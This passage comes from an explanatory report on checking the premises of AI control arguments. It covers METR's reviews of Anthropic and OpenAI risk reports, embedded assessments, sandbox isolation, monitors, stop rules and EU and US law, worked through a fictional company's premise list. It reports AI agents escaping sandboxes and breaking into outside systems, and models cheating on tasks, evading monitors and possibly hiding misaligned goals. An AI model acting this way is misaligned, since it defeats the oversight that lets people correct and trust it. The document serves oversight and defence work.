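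Anthropic concluded from the July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access. Its clusters now block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. thezvi argues for going further and assuming that an AI system can escape its sandbox, instead of treating an escape as the result of a particular mistake.

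OpenAI's new design similarly assumes that attackers may compromise any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another, independent set around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly. Some of this work was still under way when the company described it in August. Its account of the new controls is an attested premise.

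Each extra layer of isolation needs its own tests. If the inner layer blocks every staged escape, the outer layer is never tested, however many tests succeed. An engineer has to switch off the inner layer in a copy of the system and attack the outer one directly. The engineer should also look for any service that both layers rely on, because a flaw in it could make both fail.

AISI's changes target P8. It is adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, and staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitors that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the remaining work.

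The institute has reason not to rely on newer models behaving better. In simulations it reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Restricting the connection makes P8 easier to check, because engineers can test whether an agent can reach anything beyond a short list of approved sites. They would still have to consider what an agent could do on those sites, since a public code-hosting service is a normal place to download tools, but AISI's agent also tried to plant its code on one.

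## Checking premises from outside the company

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have described the controls they added after the incidents of 2026, but outsiders have no evidence for most of these changes beyond those statements. An independent reviewer would have to examine the systems themselves to verify them, and few outsiders can. Most reviewers see a report, a model and whatever answers the company gives them. METR has tried several ways to get around this problem since 2025, first by asking companies to confirm specific premises and later by working inside them.

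### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who tests a model through a developer's interface can measure how well it performs but can't see how the developer trained it. If training had taught the model to hide an ability, the results would be misleading. METR therefore began listing such assumptions and asking the developer to confirm them. It did this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and again when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). That report had concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

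METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist and explains how the reviewers used it:

1. The reviewer lists the assumptions its judgement depends on.
2. The developer states whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains its answer.
3. The reviewer asks the developer to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knows better can object.
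4. The reviewer asks for more detail where an answer seems important or incomplete.
5. The reviewer privately interviews employees who haven't seen the answers and compares their accounts with the company's.

Anthropic's checklist contained ten main assumptions. Some were about training, including one that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. Others were about METR's access, including one that METR could get roughly the same performance from the model as Anthropic's own staff. Several covered only what the company knew, including one that nobody had observed the model deliberately performing badly during training. METR added that Anthropic should have been running monitoring able to detect this. Otherwise, a company that had never looked could truthfully confirm the assumption.

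METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know the questions but not which assumptions the company confirmed. Anthropic also gave METR estimates of how much effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, had grown between its models. These estimates helped rule out a sudden jump in ability, but METR couldn't verify them.

The interviews were limited too. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat, and METR was free to approach other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication. That person's account didn't substantially conflict with the company's answers. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, one randomly chosen interviewee would have at most a 10% chance of revealing it, and METR would need 29 such interviews to have a 95% chance of reaching someone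 who knew.

### An answer that changed

During the review, Anthropic's answer about how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning came into doubt. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out what a monitor would flag. The pilot report's second claim, that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, depended on this not having happened.

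Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. METR asked for details, as it did on four other subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result. It also described, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressure in that model, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

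Because of the correction, METR only "mostly" agreed with the second claim. It thought that a model could learn not to write about misaligned goals, and might be able to do simple reasoning about them without writing it down. It still accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

Anthropic's first answer moved the premise from assumed to attested, but the company had evidently not looked closely enough before giving it. When asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked more closely and found the evidence. The method depends on the developer's willingness to investigate, because METR would have learned nothing more if the company had simply repeated its first answer. The corrected answer is also an attested premise, since METR never inspected the training records.

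Reviewers need to ask this question again for every model, as the later error in training Claude Mythos Preview showed.

### From checklist to questionnaire

METR made the next set of assurances easier to use by publishing a table in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that paired five of METR's assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's statements. Two of these statements would belong in a control argument. OpenAI said it didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model performed no security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it was assuming the statements were true and had not independently verified any of them. In one row, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information, so readers can see that METR's conclusion needs a premise there but not what the premise is.

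In 2026, METR extended its questions from single models to whole companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The process had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI.
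2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its nonpublic information. If five companies took part and the one with the worst monitoring withdrew, the report would make the industry's monitoring look better than it was, and readers would not know that a company had left.

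Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these terms. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the terms helps readers judge them. However, the fact that the report doesn't criticise a company is weak evidence that the company's safeguards work.

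OpenAI later updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire for the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing a questionnaire could show which answers have changed since the last model. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use had detected misbehaviour and that the company had shared the incidents. That reassurance did not apply to the cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI's agents escaped from about two weeks later, which was run without reasoning monitors. METR had warned that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's systems.

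### Premises METR disputed in 2026

Reviewers can challenge an argument's reasoning even when they can't inspect the systems behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, examines the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed with that conclusion but disputed several of the premises:

- **Tests show how the model normally behaves.** METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.
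- **The tests would have caught serious misalignment.** METR knew of minor misbehaviour that they had missed. It also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in quite the same way.
- **The model can't do much harmful reasoning out of sight.** Anthropic had not measured this with training designed to bring out the ability. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning switched off.
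- **No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale.** Anthropic had listed this premise in its 2025 report but not in the new one. METR wanted it back, because another developer might have weaker safeguards and give the model better opportunities for sabotage.

METR was most doubtful about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It marked its agreement as "Uncertain".

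Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers resolved METR's objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

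Anthropic also revised its report during the review, which led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published a review of each version and recommends the review of the original. That review lets readers see which weaknesses Anthropic had missed before it got outside help.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. When Anthropic contacted these five again, four gave the lower answer and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met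 the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies further problems with the survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers, and only employees whose answers implied a higher risk received follow-up questions. Anthropic also assumed that AI research was a good early indicator for other sciences, and that the risk was low as long as AI could not fully automate research. METR thought the first assumption was probably true but needed an argument. It disputed the second because AI could greatly speed up research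 while people still chose its direction.

METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

Months without an incident are usually weak evidence, as the Nimrod accident showed. They are better evidence here because many people were using Opus 4.6, and anyone who automated a field of research with it would have had good reason to announce it. They are much weaker evidence against hidden misalignment, since a misaligned model might be waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic also couldn't have used this evidence when it decided to release the model, so agreement with the conclusion in May doesn't show that the argument was good enough in February.

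By November, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR saw extensive nonpublic data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR responded with a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer who saw it might have reached a different view.

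### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed making embedded assessments a regular practice. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and get roughly the same access to its systems, documents and staff as an employee who does similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

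METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 shows why access matters. METR found a flaw in how the system identified internal agent traffic, and called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only a description of the monitor probably would not have asked about it.

The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR worked there with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators planned two days on site and stayed for six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could ask how OpenAI had put the data together and request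 a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so they still had to rely on OpenAI for some premises about the incident.

In October, METR announced a third exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testers found new flaws at two companies within a year, which suggests that developers' own tests miss a good deal.

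Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover at least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of models. They also recommend the following terms:

- Evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.
- Assessments run continuously, because a developer's systems change too often for an occasional visit to stay accurate.
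- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and state whether any redaction affects its conclusions.
- A senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement. Much of the proposal remains untried. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of agents' permissions and security controls, which arguments about confinement depend on. Developers may be especially reluctant to let evaluators examine these systems, since a detailed account of how a sandbox works would help an attacker.

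### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside checks compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The frameworks must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

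A compliance audit doesn't necessarily test a control argument's premises. Suppose the fictional company promises in its framework to test the monitor every quarter. An auditor could inspect four test reports and confirm that the company kept its promise, even if every report showed that the monitor missed half the attacks. The audit would be much more useful if the company promised a minimum detection rate and the auditor repeated the test.

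California's SB 53 requires less outside checking. Developers must send risk summaries to a public authority every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but the statements in them are still only attested by the developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. Those evaluations can establish what a model can do, but a control argument also needs evidence about the systems around the model.

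### Access and the freedom to publish

A reviewer usually has to accept conditions in return for access. METR's engagements since October 2025 show how these have varied.

| Engagement | What METR received | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report; written and spoken answers | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
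| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Access to the model; OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report; answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could redact information or veto publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and their reasoning; nonpublic information from four companies | Companies controlled their own nonpublic information and could leave silently |
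| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model and its reasoning; questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive nonpublic data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information |

METR published the four-company report without needing anyone's approval, but it again needed OpenAI's approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its independence has not grown steadily with its access. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

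METR is funded by donations, which limits its financial conflict of interest, although AI companies have given it model access and free usage. Its dependence on companies for access is harder to remove, because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. The Illinois law requires developers to have an auditor, but each developer still chooses and hires its own.

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to check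 the researchers' conclusions.

Working on site reduces the risk of such a theft, because evaluators can use company machines and leave sensitive files where they are. But they may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. US law already bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised.

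Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A court may order a company to hand over an evaluator's findings, as one did when it ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but they would bring back the problem of silent exits, and the companies with the worst findings would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

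### What each arrangement can verify

The arrangements differ in which premises they can move from assumed to attested, and which they can move from attested to verified.

| Arrangement | From assumed to attested | From attested to verified |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or questionnaire | Facts about training, hidden abilities and internal use | Nothing, unless someone then inspects the evidence |
| Employee interviews | Details the company's answers left out | Only that the people interviewed agree with those answers |
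| Review of a report and its private evidence | Explanations the company adds in reply to questions | Whether the published summary matches the evidence the reviewer saw |
| Outside tests of a model | That the tested model is as capable as the one staff use | The model's performance on those tasks |
| Embedded assessment | Premises the evaluators ask about but have no time to test | The coverage, detection rates and permissions they test themselves |
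| Compliance audit | Statements the auditor accepts from the company | Whether the company met the legal duties examined |

Any of these checks can also refute a premise. The fictional company's P2b, that sessions outside the standard coding tool reach the monitor, has no evidence and no owner. If a reviewer put it on a checklist, someone would have to take responsibility for it. The monitoring lead might confirm it from memory, which would make it attested. If the reviewer then asked to see a sub-agent's session in the log and the lead couldn't find one, that would refute the premise within an hour.

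An embedded evaluator could go further by starting 300 sessions, including sub-agents, from every tool on the company's systems. If the monitor read all 300, that would verify P2b for those tools and that version. P4, the premise that the red team's attacks are realistic, would remain an assumption, because outsiders have no representative collection of real attacks either.

Redactions can undo some of this for the public. If the company removed the list of tools from the evaluator's report, readers would know that an independent test had taken place but not whether it covered the tool that mattered to them. They should then treat the full premise as attested, even though the evaluator had verified part of it.

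## Keeping the premise list true after the system changes

No matter who checks a premise, the result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the check, so the fictional company also has to decide how long each result stays valid.

### Why checks expire

The company itself makes many of the changes that undermine a check. A new model may find a way out of a sandbox that held its predecessor. A new tool brings accounts and network connections that no earlier test covered, and one changed setting can switch off a monitor. The company knows about these changes in advance, so it can list the premises that each one affects and recheck them before going ahead.

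After a software flaw is disclosed, an agent that knows about it may be able to escape a sandbox that nobody has changed. A model can also become more capable without retraining, because better surrounding software can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

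A verified premise therefore needs a list of events that invalidate it, and an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that someone opens a route out of the sandbox without recording it. If a test confirms P7, the premise that there is no such route, then P7 has an 88% chance of still being true after 13 weeks and a 59% chance after a year. To keep the chance at 95% or more, the company has to repeat the test every five weeks. The 1% is invented, but a company could estimate its own figure from how often its repeated checks fail.

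When a check expires, the premise goes back to being assumed. It may still be true, but nobody has checked it for the current system.

### Safety performance indicators

Between checks, a company can track a measurement that would reveal a false premise. Makers of self-driving vehicles already do this under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines these as measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting.

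A measurement without a threshold doesn't qualify. For example, a camera might miss 1% of pedestrians, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicle's other sensors detect. A measurement with no bearing on a safety claim, such as how smoothly the car takes corners, doesn't qualify either.

An indicator also differs from a monitor that stops a vehicle when something goes wrong. If a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident might be the one it allowed for, so the manufacturer has to check the whole fleet's record to find out whether the rate is too high. Likewise, one missed attack doesn't refute the fictional company's P3, which requires the monitor to flag at least 70% of attacks like the red team's, but one connection through an unlisted route does refute P7.

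UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning before harm occurs. The standard doesn't allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For an AI agent, damage to a live system would be a lagging indicator, and a rise in blocked connection attempts would be a leading one.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to cover them all. They also note that the response can fail, for instance because staff don't find the cause in time or impose restrictions that are too weak.

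An agent, unlike a car, might try to keep its indicators within their thresholds, so the company should take its measurements somewhere the agent can't alter them. It should also plant test cases regularly to confirm that an indicator that reads zero can still detect problems.

### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system is in use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai applied the idea to an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derived indicators from the safeguards in its safety case and used the measurements to revise the estimated risk. A weak safeguard therefore raises an alarm and also changes the risk estimate.

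Carmen Cârlan and colleagues extended this approach to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They propose a management system that combines safety performance indicators with arguments that software can check for consistency against the current state of the AI system. When something changes, the software identifies the affected parts of the argument and people decide how to revise them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattack capabilities, which shows how a developer could organise the work but not how many real changes the method would catch. They also stress that the original argument still has to be correct, especially for the most severe risks. If the company had never thought of P9, that an escaped agent can't switch off the monitor, no update to the list would have prompted anyone to check it.

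### Monitoring assumptions as the system runs

Some researchers try to estimate, moment by moment, whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method for machines steered by neural networks. Engineers can prove that such a machine is safe under certain assumptions, for example about how accurate its sensors are, but the proof no longer applies if the real conditions are different. The method has three steps:

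1. Write the condition for safety as a logical formula made up of separate assumptions.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it is true.
3. Combine these probabilities according to the formula.

The estimates have to be calibrated, meaning an assumption should hold in about 90% of the cases where its monitor gives it a 90% probability. It is hard to build one monitor for everything a proof assumes, so it helps to split the condition into parts, some of which are easy to measure. The assumptions also have to be relevant to safety, because an alarm is of little use if the machine usually stays safe when the assumption fails.

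Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill, and on an underwater vehicle. In both cases the combined estimate was better calibrated than the individual monitors, and it predicted safety violations.

The fictional company already has a suitable formula, since its main claim holds only if P1, P6, P7 and P8 are all true. Suppose monitors give a probability of 0.99 for P1 (the settings are as described), 0.98 for P6 (the agent holds only its listed permissions) and, after some unexplained network traffic, 0.60 for P7. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 0.58. P8, the premise that the listed permissions and routes are harmless, has no obvious monitor, so 0.58 is only an upper limit on the company's confidence in its main claim.

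Calibration is probably the main obstacle. Researchers can run a simulated car thousands of times and count how often each assumption fails, but a company may have seen its sandbox fail once or never, which is too little data to tell whether an estimate of 0.60 is accurate. A simple threshold is cruder, but the company can use it without knowing the probability of failure.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

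A company also has to decide in advance what it will do when a premise fails. OpenAI addressed this problem in its 28 September 2026 guidelines on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone who didn't write it then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and puts both in an objection report, to which the training team has to respond. The reviewers include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or a vice-president of research. Any one of them can veto the run.

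Once training is under way, the run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all related runs. This second rule is the closest published equivalent to withdrawing every claim that depends on a refuted premise, and it requires a record of which runs rely on the same safeguard.

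The first rule's automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped a run at OpenAI in June 2026, because staff answered the alert but let the run continue. This happened about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The second rule might have stopped the run if staff had recognised that agents exchanging messages undermined the argument for isolation.

When it published the guidelines, OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. Other measures were further along:

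| Measure | Status, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training after the July incident | Carried out by August 2026 |
| Central system that can halt the output of research models | In operation |
| Training without internet access, with an automatic stop if a model gets online | In place by November 2026 |
| Objection report, individual vetoes and automatic pause for unanswered alerts | Recommended in September 2026, with adoption under way |
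| Plan to pause all related runs when a safety case may be invalid | Recommended in September 2026, with adoption under way |

The pause is the best evidence that OpenAI will stop work when its safeguards are in doubt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported the pause on 18 August, along with a decision to hold back the company's largest run. That was about six weeks before the guidelines, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI will follow a written rule when the reason for stopping is less obvious.

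OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, also called Control Room, as connected to every research workload that runs a model and able to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, model output stops too. This is a sensible default, because otherwise an agent could escape control by disabling the system.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time spent on detection and review. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a job the agent has already scheduled, which is the problem behind the fictional company's P10.

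OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, details the offline training environments and the automatic stop. In a premise list, all these measures would count as attested.

### The EU Code of Practice

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risks writes a Model Report before putting the model on the market. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold.

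If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification, it must update the report. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
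- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the tests were less valid than the developer thought, or that its assessment is materially wrong for some other reason.

The last two are valuable because they don't require the developer to have foreseen the problem. Developers must also tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, about material changes in the wider risks. One of the code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which would weaken any monitor that relies on that reasoning.

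When a developer deliberately changes a model, it has to finish updating its report before the changed model goes on the market. Other updates are due within a "reasonable" time. A developer's most capable models need a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities, tendencies and access haven't changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

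These duties are much slower than a stop rule. After confirming an update, a developer normally has five business days to submit it to the AI Office, while an agent could exploit a new flaw within minutes. The update rule requires a revised document, and the code treats the decision whether to keep using the model as a separate step. Developers can also send the report to the AI Office privately, so the public may never see the conditions. Many control arguments concern models that a company uses only internally, and these may have no Model Report.

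The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

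OpenAI states in its published governance framework that it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. But outsiders would need to see those conditions to know whether any have occurred.

### What happens when P7 fails

The fictional company now gives P1 and P7 complete entries. On 4 May its audit team tests both on release 4.2.

| | P1. The settings running are the settings described | P7. The sandbox has no unlisted route out |
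|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Platform lead | Infrastructure lead |
| **Check on 4 May** | Every setting matched the approved list | Harmless test messages failed to get out through any service |
| **Expiry** | 8 June, or any new release or change of settings | 8 June, or any change of model, tool or sandbox, or a newly disclosed flaw in the sandbox's software |
| **Indicator** | Number of settings that differ from the approved list, read at the start of each session | Number of connections from the sandbox to unapproved addresses, counted at an outer firewall |
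| **Threshold** | One | One |
| **Stop rule** | Pause all sessions until the audit team has repeated the check | Pause all sessions until the audit team has repeated the check |

The stop rules also apply when a check expires or an indicator stops reporting. The audit team decides when work can resume, because the owners may be under pressure to get the agents running again.

On 19 May, the supplier of the sandbox's package service announces a flaw. P7's indicator has stayed at zero since the test, but the announcement is one of the events that invalidate the check, so P7 becomes assumed and the sessions pause. An auditor repeats the test with the flaw in mind, and this time a harmless message reaches the company's server outside the sandbox, which refutes P7.

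The company next looks up every claim whose premise sets contain P7:

| Claim | Before | After P7 is refuted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will not do serious damage outside its sandbox | One premise set: P1, P6, P7 and P8 | No set left, so the company withdraws the claim |
| The safeguards would stop most attempts at serious damage | Two sets, one for monitoring and one for confinement | Keeps its monitoring set: P1 to P5, P9 and P10 |
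| The monitor flags at least 70% of attacks like the red team's | Verified on release 4.1 | Unaffected by P7, but needs a new test for release 4.2 |
| The settings running are the settings described | Verified on release 4.2 | Stands, because the flaw was in the software and every setting was as described |

The weaker claim still holds, but it has little support left. P4, P9, P10 and parts of P2 and P5 are still assumed. Verifying P9 is also more urgent now, because an agent has a known way out of the sandbox and might be able to reach the monitor.

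If the route had instead come from a firewall setting that an engineer changed during a repair and forgot to restore, P1 would also have been false, and the company would have had to withdraw both the main claim and the weaker one. Staff therefore need to find out why a premise failed before they decide which claims still stand.

After the supplier fixes the flaw and the audit team repeats the test, the company can mark P7 as verified again with a new date, but it should keep the refuted entry. The route was open before 19 May, so someone has to search the records of earlier sessions for signs that an agent used it. The company should also decide in advance what the agents may do while only the weaker claim has support. If it waits until the agents are paused and a deadline is close, the weaker claim may look like a good enough reason to carry on as before.

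### False alarms, moving thresholds and stale entries

Each of these rules interrupts work, sometimes for no good reason. To keep P3 up to date, the company might plant 20 attacks every week and raise an alarm if the monitor flags fewer than 14. If the monitor's true detection rate is still 80%, the company would get a false alarm in about 9% of weeks, or four or five times a year.

The company could reduce the false alarms by lowering the threshold or by planting more attacks. The table shows how each change would affect the chance of noticing in any given week that the detection rate had fallen to 60%.

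| Weekly test | False alarms at a true rate of 80% | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks, alarm below 14 flags | Four or five a year | 75% |
| 20 attacks, alarm below 12 flags | One every two years | 40% |
| 100 attacks, alarm below 70 flags | One every three years | 98% |

Lowering the threshold takes no extra work but makes the test much less sensitive. Planting 100 attacks improves both figures, but someone has to create the attacks every week, and reviewers have to deal with the extra alerts.

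After several false alarms, managers will be tempted to choose the cheaper option even if it is the wrong one. NASA made a similar series of concessions before the loss of *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights. The design didn't allow for this damage, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The company can make it less likely by recording the reason for every new threshold, requiring approval from someone outside the team responsible for the deadline, and applying the change only to future tests. OpenAI's individual vetoes could also help, because one objection is enough to delay training, though everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

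Regular checks also take a lot of work. Checking all twelve premises every five weeks would mean about 125 checks a year. While EU officials were drafting the code of practice, an industry submission objected that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork, and asked for updates only when a model's risk changed substantially. This is a reasonable objection to rewriting a long report on a fixed schedule. But expiry dates are meant to catch changes nobody has noticed, and a company that updates only in response to known changes will miss those. It can reduce the work by automating the checks of settings, logs and network routes and reserving its experts for premises such as P4 and P8.

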